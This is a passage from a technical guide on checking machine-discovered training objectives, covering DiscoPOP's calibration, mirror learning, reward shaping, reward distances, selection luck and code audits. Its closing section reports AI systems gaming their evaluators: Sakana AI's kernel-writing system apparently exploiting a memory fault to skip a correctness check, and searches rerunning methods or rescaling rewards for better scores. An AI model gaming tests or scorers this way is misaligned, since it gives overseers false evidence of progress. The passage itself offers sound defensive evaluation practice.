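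The criterion extends to mistakes that are not equally bad. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the model should answer yes whenever the probability of disease exceeds 10%. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (2010) shows that the two slopes at zero, weighted by 10% and 90%, must then cancel, so the loss for a positive example must be nine times as steep at zero as the loss for a negative one.

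Calibration also limits how many mistakes a nearly optimal model can make. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, in *Large margin classifiers*, relate a model's excess loss, meaning its distance above the lowest possible expected loss, to its excess error rate. Let $\psi(\theta)$ be the gap between the two minima in the definition at $\eta=(1+\theta)/2$. If $\psi$ is convex,

$$\psi(\text{excess error rate})\le\text{excess loss}$$

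*Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) adds that for a calibrated loss, $\psi$ approaches zero only if its input does. Driving the excess loss to zero therefore drives the excess errors to zero.

Both results concern the lowest expected loss that any function could reach. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* warns that such results apply only if the class of models is very rich or happens to contain the best predictor.

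A loss can also be calibrated for one goal but not for another. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) studies linear models whose inputs an attacker can alter slightly, so a score close to zero counts as a mistake even if its sign is right. When both labels are equally likely, a calibrated loss $\phi$ must therefore have a higher average of $\phi(a)$ and $\phi(-a)$ for scores $a$ near zero than for scores further out. But for every convex $\phi$ that average is lowest at zero, so logistic loss, squared error and the hinge loss are not calibrated for this goal. Convex losses can be calibrated for it only under an extra assumption that limits how noisy the labels are.

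### DiscoPOP's calibration

DiscoPOP isn't convex, so the slope test doesn't apply and the engineer has to use the full definition. Suppose a share $\eta$ of raters prefer the first of two responses. The score is $x=\beta\rho$, where $\rho$ is the margin in favour of that response. The table gives the lowest expected DiscoPOP loss on each side of $x=0$, calculated from the formula with $\tau=0.05$. The last column converts the best score into a probability using the Bradley-Terry model, as in DPO's derivation.

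| Raters who prefer the response | Lowest loss, right sign | Lowest loss, wrong sign | Probability implied by the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.787 | 0.793 | 62% |
| 60% | 0.738 | 0.808 | 69% |
| 70% | 0.649 | 0.807 | 76% |
| 80% | 0.518 | 0.801 | 83% |
| 90% | 0.330 | 0.794 | 91% |
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.787 | 99% |

In every row, the loss is lowest where the sign is correct, so an exact minimiser would rank the two responses correctly even though DiscoPOP's slope at the start points the wrong way. This was calculated numerically at only six percentages, so it is not a proof.

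There is reason to expect the same result in between. Flipping the sign of a score changes the expected loss by $(2\eta-1)$ times the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(-x)$, where $f$ is the DiscoPOP loss. Beyond a distance of about 0.21 from zero, $f$ is lower on the positive side, so flipping a score with the wrong sign always lowers the expected loss. Closer to zero, the loss never falls below 0.786, and in every row except the first, some score with the correct sign has a loss below that. In the first row, the best score with the correct sign has only a slightly lower loss than the best one with the wrong sign.

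The figures in the last column suggest that DiscoPOP is calibrated, although its minima do not give the true probabilities. When raters split evenly, the loss has two equally good minima, at about +0.48 and −0.48, with a high point between them. The implied probability is therefore 62% or 38% rather than 50%. DPO's minimum gives the true share of raters in every row.

In theory, DiscoPOP has a stronger guarantee about errors than DPO. If a model's expected loss is within 0.03 of the minimum, the bound limits excess errors to about 9 percentage points under DiscoPOP and about 24 under DPO. The difference comes from pairs where the preference is nearly even. For these pairs, a score with the wrong sign increases the expected loss, relative to the best score, much more under DiscoPOP than under DPO.

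Gradient descent may never get near that minimum. With 80% agreement, the slope of the expected loss at $x=0$ is $0.6\times0.78$, or about +0.47. If the score of a pair could move independently, descent would lower it to about −0.14 and stop there, with an expected loss of 0.80 and the wrong response ranked higher. Calibration describes where the minimum is, but training starts at zero and has to cross a hump to reach it. A convex loss doesn't have this problem, because the slope at zero that makes it calibrated also moves descent in the right direction. Anyone checking a non-convex loss for calibration should also check its slope at zero.

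### Policy improvement and mirror learning

In reinforcement learning, the property worth proving is that each update leaves the policy no worse. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, prove this for a large family of algorithms. In its simplest form, the update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a)-D(\pi\mid s)\Big]$$

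Here $A_{\text{old}}$ is the advantage of an action under the old policy, and $D$ is the drift, the average over actions of the drift function that Lu and colleagues learned. The engineer may also restrict the maximisation to policies near the old one. $D$ has to meet three conditions in every state:

1. It is never negative.
2. It is zero when the new policy equals the old one.
3. Its gradient with respect to the new policy is also zero at that point.

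If these hold, along with some continuity conditions, the expected return never falls from one update to the next, and the sequence of returns converges to the best return any policy can achieve. Each update also raises the return by at least the average drift from the old policy to the new one.

The first two conditions imply the improvement. Keeping the old policy in a state scores zero there, since its average advantage and drift are both zero. If the new policy scores at least zero in every state, its average advantage in each state is at least as large as its drift, which can't be negative. A policy whose average advantage is non-negative in every state is no worse than the old one.

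The third condition keeps training from stopping early. Suppose that moving a share $\delta$ of probability to a better action gains $0.1\delta$. If the drift is $5\delta^2$, whose slope at zero is zero, the gain exceeds the drift for small moves, and the difference is largest at $\delta=0.01$. If the drift is $0.2\delta$, it exceeds the gain for every move, so the policy stays where it is although a better one exists.

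PPO's clipping meets the conditions because its penalty is exactly zero while the probability ratio stays inside the clipping range. An early variant, PPO-KL, fails them because it raised or lowered the strength of its penalty by a constant factor, depending on how far the last update had moved the policy. These jumps break the continuity the theorem needs. Kuba and colleagues suggest this explains why the variant performed poorly, and point out that later researchers got good results with a fixed penalty. The explanation is plausible, but a penalty that changes abruptly could also cause trouble for reasons unrelated to the theorem. Experiments by Kuba and colleagues confirm the predicted improvement in three very small games, with one run per algorithm.

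### A drift network that meets the conditions by design

Lu and colleagues built the three conditions into the network behind Learnt Policy Optimisation, so every candidate in their search met them. The last step computes $\max(0,\,v-10^{-6})$, where $v$ is the network's output plus PPO's penalty. At a probability ratio of 1, $v$ is zero because all the inputs are zero and the network has no constant terms.

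The small shift in the last step makes the gradient zero at $r=1$. The penalty begins only when $v$ exceeds one millionth, so the penalty is flat in a small region around $r=1$. Without the shift, it could have a kink at $r=1$, flat on one side and steep on the other.

That region can be extremely small. If $v$ rises with a slope of 2, the penalty starts when the ratio differs from 1 by 0.0000005, far less than most gradient steps would move it. At the scale of such a step, the penalty behaves like the kinked one that the third condition is meant to exclude. This is also why the gradient spikes that Lu and colleagues saw near $r=1$ are compatible with the theorem. The hand-written formula for Discovered Policy Optimisation meets the condition more convincingly, because its penalty for a good action near $r=1$ is about $((r-1)A)^3/12$, which is only 0.00008 at a ratio of 1.1 and an advantage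 of 1.

### When the maximisation is approximate

Lu and colleagues write that their algorithm inherits convergence guarantees by construction. But these guarantees apply to the exact update, and in practice programs replace its maximisation step with a few gradient steps on sampled experience, using estimated advantages.

Part of the theorem still applies, so any new policy that scores at least zero in every state is an improvement, however the program found it. But gradient steps raise the average score over sampled states, and that average can rise even when the score is negative in some of them. Suppose the new policy scores +1 in state X and -0.5 in state Y, and the old policy visited both equally often. The average score is +0.25. If the new policy spends 80% of its time in Y, its average score over the states it visits is $0.2\times1-0.8\times0.5=-0.2$, so the return falls.

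A new policy that exactly maximises the objective can't do worse than the old one in Y. If it did, a third policy could score higher by keeping the old behaviour in Y and copying the new policy everywhere else, so the new policy wouldn't be the maximum. A neural network can't generally make that replacement, because changing its behaviour in Y means changing weights that also determine its behaviour in X.

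The theorem also can't help an engineer choose between drift functions, because it holds for every valid one. That includes a drift of zero everywhere, which amounts to PPO without clipping. The same proof covers this objective, PPO and the learned penalty, yet large unclipped updates make training unstable in practice. The theorem shows that the learned penalty wouldn't prevent an exact learner from reaching the best policy, but the evidence that it helps a real learner comes from training runs.

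### Learned mirror maps for preference losses

*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* restricts its search to losses with a derivation like DPO's. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence in DPO's derivation with a wider family, the Bregman divergences, each defined by a mirror map. In their version, one increasing function $\phi$ determines the map. Solving for the reward gives

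$$r(y)=\beta\,\phi^{-1}(\pi^*(y))-\beta\,\phi^{-1}(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))+c$$

where $c$ is the same for both responses to a prompt and so cancels in a comparison. Training then maximises $g$ of the reward difference between the chosen and the rejected response, for some increasing function $g$. If $\phi^{-1}$ is the logarithm and $g$ is $\log\sigma$, the result is DPO.

The search represents $\phi^{-1}$ and $g$ by small neural networks with non-negative weights and increasing activation functions, so their outputs never fall as their inputs rise. Raising the chosen response's probability, or lowering the rejected one's, therefore never makes the objective worse. This rules out a hump like DiscoPOP's for every input, without the need to plot the curve. Likelihood displacement can still occur, because the two responses share the model's weights.

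The derivation assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability and that training finds the exact optimum. It also does not determine $g$. DPO's $\log\sigma$ follows from the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose, but the only support for a learned $g$ is its results.

Those results didn't carry over to language models, where the objectives with a learned $g$ performed poorly. The search ran on a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn from preference pairs to walk without using one leg. With 30% of the labels flipped, the best discovered objective earned a return of 3,417, compared with 2,049 for the best of nine existing methods. Alfano and colleagues suspect that the objectives with a learned $g$ overfit to the robot task. They also note that the search had used the learned functions only on log-probabilities between −14 and −8, and that their shape is less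 regular outside that range.

The non-negative weights fix the sign of the slope but don't limit its size. One of the permitted activations is $x^3$, whose slope is 300 at −10 and 120,000 at −200, and the log-probability of a long answer can easily reach −200. When the search kept $g$ fixed at $\log\sigma$, it returned DPO or a variant of another known loss, CPO. Alfano and colleagues then used what they had learned from the search to write by hand the preference loss that did well on language models.

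### Rewards that keep the best policy

For a discovered reward, an engineer may want to know whether it has the same best policy as the reward it replaces. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the extra terms that are always safe to add. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, with a potential of zero for states that end the episode. For each move from $s$ to $s'$, add

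$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a whole episode the discounted terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. This term depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that adding any extra term that depends on the move but lacks this form changes the best policy in some environment.

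An agent moves between three states in a row, called Start, Middle and Goal. From Middle it can go back to Start or on to Goal, where it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight from Start to Goal gives a return of 0.9. To speed up learning, someone might add a bonus of 0.5 for each arrival at Middle, or use a potential of 0.5 for Middle and zero elsewhere.

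| | Original | Bonus at Middle | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to Middle | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Middle to Start | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Middle to Goal | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Return, straight to Goal | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Return, back and forth forever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

With the simple bonus, the best policy is to walk back and forth and never reach Goal. The potential-based term also rewards the step towards Middle, but subtracts that reward when the agent leaves.

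To test a finished reward, the engineer subtracts the original reward from it and tries to solve for the potentials. For the simple bonus, the move from Middle to Goal adds nothing, so $\Phi(\text{Middle})$ must be 0. The move from Start to Middle adds 0.5, so $\Phi(\text{Start})$ must be −0.5. The move from Middle back to Start would then have to add −0.45, but it adds 0, so no potentials can produce this bonus.

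The thirst penalty that Singh and colleagues found fails the same test. Their best reward gives a hungry agent −0.05 per step when it is thirsty and −0.01 when it is not, while the fitness-based reward is zero in both cases. Because an agent can stay in either condition for many steps, these values determine both potentials. With a discount factor of 0.99, the potential is 5 when the agent is thirsty and 1 when it is not. A potential-based reward would then have to penalize the agent by about 4 points for taking a drink, but the discovered reward has no such penalty.

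The thirst penalty can still be a good reward despite this failure, because the guarantee concerns the best policy, which a learner with a short life never reaches. An engineer could restrict a search to potentials, which would make the result safe for a learner with unlimited experience, but the search would exclude rewards like the thirst penalty.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

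A reward that fails the equivalence test may be nearly equivalent to the original or its complete opposite. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) introduced EPIC, a distance that measures how much two rewards differ without training an agent, and *STARC* (Skalse et al., 2023) introduced a family of such distances. All of them ignore potential-based terms and positive scaling.

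One distance in the STARC family works in three steps. The first replaces each reward by a standard version,

$$C(s,s')=R(s,s')+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

where $V$ is the expected return from a state under some fixed policy, such as choosing at random. Adding a potential-based term to $R$ lowers $V(s)$ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, so $C$ stays the same. The second step divides $C$ by its overall size, and the third measures the distance between the two results.

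In the three-state example, with a random choice at Middle, the original reward gives $C=0$ for the first move, −0.16 for going back and +0.16 for going on to Goal. The potential-based version gives the same three numbers, so its distance from the original is zero. The simple bonus gives 0, +0.22 and −0.22. After rescaling, these are the original values with their signs reversed, so its distance from the original is the largest possible.

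Comparing the raw rewards would have been misleading, because across the three moves the original correlates more strongly with the harmful bonus (0.87) than with the harmless potential-based version (0.54). Ma and colleagues used such raw correlations to compare GPT-4's rewards with human ones. Some of the weak correlations they found could therefore come from potential-based differences, which don't affect the best policy. Recomputing the correlations with EPIC or STARC would show how many of them do.

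EPIC compares two reward functions by averaging each over randomly drawn states and actions to remove potential shaping, then computing the correlation between the results. It doesn't require a model of the environment, but the average can include transitions that never occur there. STARC uses the environment's real transitions, and Skalse and colleagues prove that its distances give upper and lower bounds on how much return an agent could lose by optimising one reward instead of the other.

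Both need a reference reward. For a discovered reward, the natural reference is the fitness function, which omits whatever its designers failed to measure. A small distance therefore shows that the discovered reward agrees with the fitness function, including its omissions. A large distance may only reflect the extra guidance that a limited learner needed.

### Bounding the slope of a neural loss

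The non-negative networks in the preference search have a proven slope sign, but none of the neural losses described so far has a certified limit on the size of its slope over the whole range of inputs. Lu and colleagues relied on heat maps, which can miss a narrow spike between two plotted points.

For a network as small as theirs, a rough limit takes a few lines. Before the last step, the learned part of the penalty is $\sum_j v_j\tanh(u_j\cdot x)$, where $x$ is the list of eight inputs and $u_j$ and $v_j$ are the weights of hidden unit $j$. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so

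$$\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\sum_j v_j\tanh(u_j\cdot x)\right|\le\sum_j|v_j|\left|u_j\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial r}\right|$$

For ratios between 0.5 and 2 and advantages between −3 and 3, none of the eight inputs changes faster than about 8.3 per unit of $r$. The engineer can therefore compute a limit on the slope with respect to $r$ from the 128 units' weights alone. PPO's penalty adds at most $|A|$ to the slope, and the final step either leaves the slope unchanged or sets it to zero.

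A single limit on the slope over the whole range will probably be much larger than the true maximum, because the contributions of the network's units partly cancel. Dividing the range into small cells and computing a limit for each gives a tighter result, and can also prove that the slope has the right sign throughout a cell. This is practical with two inputs, the ratio and the advantage, but not with the 1,280 inputs of Learned Policy Gradient. Even for the small network, the limit holds only inside the chosen range. The slope of $\log r$ grows without bound as the ratio $r$ approaches zero, so the training program would have to stop, or clip the ratio, whenever the ratio leaves the range.

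## Testing whether a discovered objective holds up

A proof about an exact learner doesn't show that an objective trains a real network better than a hand-written one. The search does supply one good result for its winner, but only because it picked the winner by that result. The engineer needs new evidence, from five tests:

1. Repeat the training run with new random seeds.
2. Train on tasks that the search never scored.
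3. Change the hyperparameters, for the baseline as well as the new objective.
4. Train models of other sizes.
5. Read the code that the search scored and check that it does what its description claims.

The last test costs almost nothing, so an engineer may prefer to do it first.

### Selection luck

Suppose a search tries $n$ candidates that all train equally good models, and each score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the best score exceeds the true value by

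$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. This comes to $1.54\sigma$ for 10 candidates, $2.51\sigma$ for 100 and $3.24\sigma$ for 1,000. A search over 100 equally good losses will therefore report a winner about 2.5 standard deviations above the rest.

Real candidates also differ in quality. If their true scores vary with standard deviation $\tau$ around a mean $m$, the best estimate of a candidate's true score is

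$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{score}-m)$$

When $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are equal, half of the winner's lead is due to luck. The engineer can measure $\sigma$ only by training with the same loss more than once.

The search that produced DiscoPOP evaluated about 100 losses, apparently with one training run each. Its top candidate, DBAQL, scored 7.978 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.888 for DPO. An MT-Bench score is the average of 160 marks out of ten, so DBAQL's lead is about 14 points out of 1,600.

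Three of the models that Lu and colleagues scored were trained on nearly the same loss, so the spread of their scores gives a rough measure of the noise. Their own DPO model scored 7.888, and Hugging Face's official DPO model, built with the same recipe, scored 7.810. The third model used GPT-4's first proposal, which subtracted 0.1 from the margin $\rho$ before applying the DPO curve. At $\beta=0.05$ this changes the slope by at most 0.5%, yet the model scored 7.709. The three scores have a mean of 7.80 and a standard deviation of about 0.09.

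With that much noise, the best of 100 losses no better than DPO would score about 8.03 on average, and the best of 30 would score about 7.98. The top score is about what luck would produce if a third of the candidates were as good as DPO and the rest were worse. Three scores give only a rough estimate of the noise, though. If the true noise were half as large, luck would produce a best score of about 7.92, and some of DBAQL's lead would be real.

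Repeat runs would have settled this. The difference between two averages of $k$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$. A lead of 0.09 equals two standard errors when $k = 8$, so the engineer would need 16 runs in all. At four GPU hours each, they would take 64 GPU hours, about a sixth of what the search used.

### Why held-out results get used up

Lu and colleagues then tested the seven losses they had listed on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares two models' answers to the same instruction. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

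| Loss | MT-Bench | Win rate against GPT-4 | Length-controlled win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, their own run | 7.888 | 11.23% | 63.34% |
| DPO, official model | 7.810 | 11.99% | 59.88% |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68% | 54.40% |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.11% | 60.94% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07% | 64.14% |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63% | 64.41% |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27% | 57.48% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21% | 65.18% |
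| PFL | 7.900 | 8.15% | 56.14% |

The seven losses' MT-Bench scores correlate only weakly with their win rates against GPT-4, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. DBAQL ranked first on MT-Bench but did worse than DPO on both win rates, while DiscoPOP beat DPO on both despite ranking sixth. KTO, a hand-written loss with an MT-Bench score of just 7.603, had a higher win rate against GPT-4 (12.57%) than four of the seven.

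A held-out result is a fair estimate of a loss's performance only if the engineer chose the loss before seeing the result. Lu and colleagues used the held-out tasks to choose DiscoPOP, so that choice was a second, smaller search. Among seven equally good losses, the highest scorer will on average land 1.35 standard deviations above their mean by chance.

Luck between training runs could account for most of DiscoPOP's advantage on the length-controlled measure in the last column, the only measure where Lu and colleagues consider its lead over the other top losses significant. The two DPO models differ by 3.46 points on this measure, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2.4 points between training runs. Luck would then put the best of seven about 3.3 points above the rest, and DiscoPOP is 3.6 points above the average of the two DPO models. The standard errors that Lu and colleagues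 give, 0.3 to 0.4 points, are far too small for this comparison because they only measure variation between questions.

An engineer can avoid the problem by splitting the held-out tasks in advance, using some to choose among the finalists and leaving at least one unused until the choice is final. If the chosen loss fails on a reserved task and the engineer picks a different loss, they need a new task to test it.

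### Staged evaluation and repeat runs in RLDiscover

RLDiscover, the system in which a language model edits working reinforcement-learning programs, gives promising candidates longer training and more seeds. Li and colleagues report these averages for a search on a locomotion task:

| Stage | Training steps | Seeds | Programs tested | GPU hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 50,000 | 1 | 230 | 37 |
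| Middle | 200,000 | 2 | 18 | 21 |
| Final | 1,000,000 | 3 | 5 | 29 |

Screening scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with final scores, and middle-stage scores had one of 0.80. Both figures combine several tasks, so the correlations arise partly because every program scores high on some tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that screening can discard programs that learn slowly at first but perform well in the end.

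They also retrained the winners and reported the new scores. Of nine winning programs for PPO and DQN, seven scored lower than they had during the search, by up to 0.071 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. A drop is expected when programs are selected partly for lucky scores. The retraining seems to have used the same three seeds as the final stage, so new seeds would have been a stricter test.

Average returns improved on all 26 task-algorithm pairs, with median gains of 39.8% for SAC, 83.6% for PPO and 32.1% for DQN. The individual runs show how differently these averages can arise:

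| Task | Starting program, three seeds | Evolved program, three seeds | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot (SAC) | 626, 687, 726 | 974, 972, 967 | +42.9% |
| Hopping robot (PPO) | 2128, 1510, 2122 | 3575, 3444, 3557 | +83.6% |
| Robot arm, open a door (SAC) | 3621, 3445, 1652 | 381, 4482, 4437 | +6.7% |
| Robot arm, push an object (SAC) | 5.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 240, 4459, 776 | 363-fold |
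| Robot arm, pick and place (SAC) | 6.8, 9.8, 3.9 | 2.9, 2887.3, 3.9 | 141-fold |

The first two gains are convincing. On the pick-and-place task, the average rose 141-fold because one run succeeded, but the median fell from 6.8 to 3.9. One success in three runs is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 91%. Li and colleagues describe such results as solutions that sometimes train.

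When runs either succeed or fail outright, the engineer should count successes over many seeds. In MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill, the starting program failed on all ten seeds and the evolved one succeeded on eight. In an earlier test with three seeds, two runs failed, which would happen in about one test in ten if the true success rate were 80%.

All nine searches that started from strong public code also improved the average, but six of the gains were smaller than the combined spread between seeds.

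Repeating the whole search is a separate test, because an unreliable search can still produce a reliable program. Li and colleagues ran three complete searches on each of four SAC tasks. The winning programs' scores had a standard deviation of 0.025 to 0.095, depending on the task.

### Fresh tasks

Li and colleagues took SAC programs from four tasks and trained each on eight other movement tasks.

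| Task the program came from | Other tasks improved | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 7 of 8 | +0.157 |
| Walker (DeepMind version) | 7 of 8 | +0.097 |
| Quadruped | 6 of 8 | +0.083 |
| Walker2d (Gymnasium version) | 2 of 8 | −0.134 |

On the quadruped task, the Walker2d program lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.26. Li and colleagues blame its hard-coded step counts and recommend schedules based on the fraction of training completed. Their experiment doesn't test that advice, since every run lasted a million steps and a switch at step 300,000 always came 30% of the way through. The switch may have come too early for tasks that take longer to learn, but a schedule based on fractions would have switched at the same point. They later replaced this program with a better one for Walker2d but did not include the new one in the transfer test.

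The team measured the improvements against its own version of SAC. On the cheetah-running task, the best transferred program reached about 0.62, while an unmodified public version of SAC reached 0.71. An engineer should compare a discovered objective with the strongest available baseline on new tasks as well as on the original one.

A change is also more likely to be general if separate searches keep finding it. Robust losses replaced squared error in nearly all the winning SAC programs, and they also appeared in all five winning programs for PPO and three of four for DQN. The most common was the Huber loss, whose slope equals the error $e$ while $|e|\le\delta$ and stays at $\pm\delta$ beyond that. It plausibly helps because these methods train on targets that contain their own noisy estimates, and squared error gives the worst of those targets the most influence. But language models generated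 all the candidates, and the Huber loss was already well known from DQN, so the agreement between searches may partly reflect what language models tend to generate.

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues obtained similar evidence without a language model. They searched over graphs of mathematical operations that compute a loss. The search rediscovered temporal-difference learning when it started from nothing. When it was given DQN as a starting point, it produced two losses that also worked on other control tasks, grid worlds and Atari games. Both losses behave like hand-written methods that correct DQN's tendency to overestimate values.

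Transfer is harder to predict for learned update rules. Oh and colleagues found Learned Policy Gradient by searching on 15 toy environments, most small enough to store a separate entry for every state. The rule beat A2C, a standard hand-written method, on most of those environments. On Atari games, a very different domain that needs deep networks and screen images, it reached superhuman scores on 14 games but remained behind A2C overall.

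*Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) extends this approach by generating the training environments adversarially instead of fixing them by hand. This is meant to expose the rule to difficulties its designers might not have thought to include.

*Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested the released rule Disco103 on small tasks that each isolate one difficulty. On a version of the game Catch that never ends, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN 0.77. On a tracking task that also never ends, DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 0.73. In a test of exploration, where the agent must make a long series of correct moves before any reward, Disco103, DQN and A2C all became unreliable at the same length. Testing a discovered objective on one new task is therefore not enough, even when that task has the property the engineer cares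 about.

Preference losses also perform unevenly across tasks. AQFL had the highest length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 of the losses Lu and colleagues tested. But when they used it to train a model to summarise forum posts, the judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's only 49.6% of the time.

### Changed hyperparameters

DiscoPOP failed when $\beta$ moved far from the one value used in its search. An engineer can test for this kind of failure by training with several values of each important setting, including values outside the range used in the search.

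Some searches give no credit for tolerating a poor setting. Oh and colleagues looked for the update rule

$$\eta^*=\arg\max_\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\,\max_\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}[G]$$

where $\eta$ stands for the rule's weights, $E$ for an environment, $\theta_0$ for the agent's starting weights and $G$ for the final return. The settings $\alpha$ include the step size. Because the maximum over $\alpha$ is inside the average over environments, a rule that works only at one precise step size in each environment scores as well as one that works at any step size. During the search, a program adjusted $\alpha$ automatically. On a new task, the user has to find it by hand.

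The units of the reward are also a setting, although engineers may not think of them as one. Luo multiplied every reward in Catch by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and trained 12 agents at each scale. Disco103 scored at least 0.8 across the whole range. When Luo reset the memory that the rule carries between updates to zero after every update, it reached 0.8 only for factors from 1 to 1,000. The memory evidently helps the rule adapt to small rewards. In a longer version of Catch, the usable range spanned only a factor of 1,000 even with the memory, so switching from euros to cents could push a task outside it.

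The baseline's settings can also determine which method wins. Luo reversed the effect of the agent's actions halfway through training and measured how well each method recovered. Disco103 beat DQN by 0.52 on a normalised scale, but DQN was learning from a store of its last 100,000 steps, many of which came from before the change. With a smaller store, matched in size to Disco103's, DQN led by 0.09. When Luo emptied DQN's store at the time of the change, its lead grew to 0.32.

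To isolate the effect of the update rule, Sygkounas and colleagues used the same policy network, optimiser and step size (0.0003) for every discovered algorithm and baseline. But that step size may suit one rule better than another, so an engineer choosing between two methods should also give both the same number of tuning runs and compare their best results.

### Other model sizes

A search usually trains small models because it has to train so many. In a side experiment, Lu and colleagues tested whether this matters. GPT-4 wrote losses for classifying small colour photographs, and the program scored each loss by training one type of network for five passes through the data. The best three losses also did well with other networks and over 100 passes. GPT-4's first proposal was cross-entropy with label smoothing, so part of the gain probably came from an existing method.

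There is little evidence on how DiscoPOP performs at different model sizes. The search used a model with seven billion parameters, and the only test at another size was on the much smaller GPT-2. That test also changed the task from conversation to film reviews, so either change might explain the failures at extreme values of $\beta$. RLDiscover's comparisons all used networks of one size.

A failure on a bigger task needs a diagnosis before anyone blames the objective. When Luo trained agents with Disco103 on the full Atari game Pong, all 30 runs ended close to the worst possible score. At one million steps, the first layer of the network returned zero for all 18 test images, so the agent was choosing actions without any information about the screen. Google DeepMind ran its search on a set of Atari games that includes Pong, so the cause is more likely to be the agent or its settings than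 Disco103.

One useful test is to train models with the new objective and with the baseline at three or more sizes, tuning the learning rate at each size, and compare the results. If the new objective's advantage falls from 4% to 2% to 1% as the models grow, there is little reason to expect a benefit at the next size up.

### Auditing the code that the search scored

Automated systems can fail without an error message. If a program can't load an evolved function, it may use the original instead, and the search then records the original's score for the new function. Li and colleagues checked for this by reloading each winner, confirming that all five of its functions were present, comparing its structure with that of the starting program and training it again.

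Those checks show that the new code loads, but not that all of it runs. Li and colleagues read the winners line by line and found that every SAC program contained a branch that could never execute. In three of the four DQN winners, the comments presented a change as the main innovation, but the training program never called the code for it. One of these comments described a gradual adjustment of the discount factor that never took place.

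Code can also run and do the opposite of what its author intended. In the winning PPO program for the hopping robot, an entropy term has the wrong sign, so it penalises varied behaviour instead of rewarding it. The program still improved the average return by 83.6%. A program's good score is therefore weak evidence that any one line is right, so the engineer should remove suspicious terms one at a time and retrain.

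On the robot-arm tasks, much of the new code is outside the loss. Every winner on these tasks rewrote the agent's observations into features such as distances to the object, so an engineer who copied only the loss might get little of the reported gain.

DBAQL, the top scorer in DiscoPOP's search, would not have passed a careful reading. Its name stands for "dynamic blended adaptive quantile loss", but the code computes the quantile and never uses it. What remains is a blend of two curves:

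$$L=v\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta\rho/0.9}\big)+(1-v)\,e^{-0.9\beta\rho},\qquad v=\sigma(\operatorname{Var}\rho)$$

The variance is calculated over the pairs that one GPU processes together, and Lu and colleagues used two at a time. If the two margins differ by 4, the variance is 8 and $v$ is 0.9997. The exponential part then has almost no effect, so the loss is effectively DPO with $\beta=0.056$ instead of 0.05. It differs substantially from DPO only while the margins are close together, mainly at the start of training. This similarity makes it more likely that the loss's lead over DPO on MT-Bench was noise.

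The audit should also cover any translation of the code. Luo rewrote Disco103 for a different software library and ran both versions on the same inputs. The outputs differed by at most 0.0016%, small enough to attribute to rounding.

### Searches that exploit the scorer

A candidate can raise its score through a fault in the scoring program without training a better model. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced large speed-ups from an AI system that wrote code for graphics processors. Outside users who ran the published code couldn't reproduce the speed-ups. The company then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

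A search can also exploit noise. In the alignment search by Chen and colleagues, monitoring caught reruns of unchanged methods. Keeping the best of five runs raises a method's score by about 1.16 standard deviations on average. Averaging all the runs removes the incentive to rerun a method for a lucky score. Detecting duplicates automatically also helps. RLDiscover discarded 18% of its generated programs this way before training, but its check matches only programs with the same structure, so a trivial edit could get past it.

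The score must come from quantities that a candidate objective can't change. In RLDiscover, the evolved code may alter the reward that the agent learns from, and the winning program for the running-cheetah task multiplies it by five. Li and colleagues score the finished policy on the environment's own return. If they had used the altered reward, the program's score would have been five times higher without the cheetah running any faster.

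An engineer can test the scorer before the search by giving it candidates whose scores are known in advance. A loss that is always zero should leave the model at its starting score, and a loss with its sign reversed should do worse. Li and colleagues found a fault that such a test would have exposed. In MountainCar, a return of −200 means that the car never reached the goal, but their normalised scale gave it 0.908 out of 1. The scores for success and failure were so close that they couldn't use the scale to rank the methods they were comparing.

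After the search, someone should score the winning objective again with a separately written program. Li and colleagues write that they read every winning objective for signs of reward hacking, but the appendix they cite for the results of this check doesn't include any.

### What to log in the first training run

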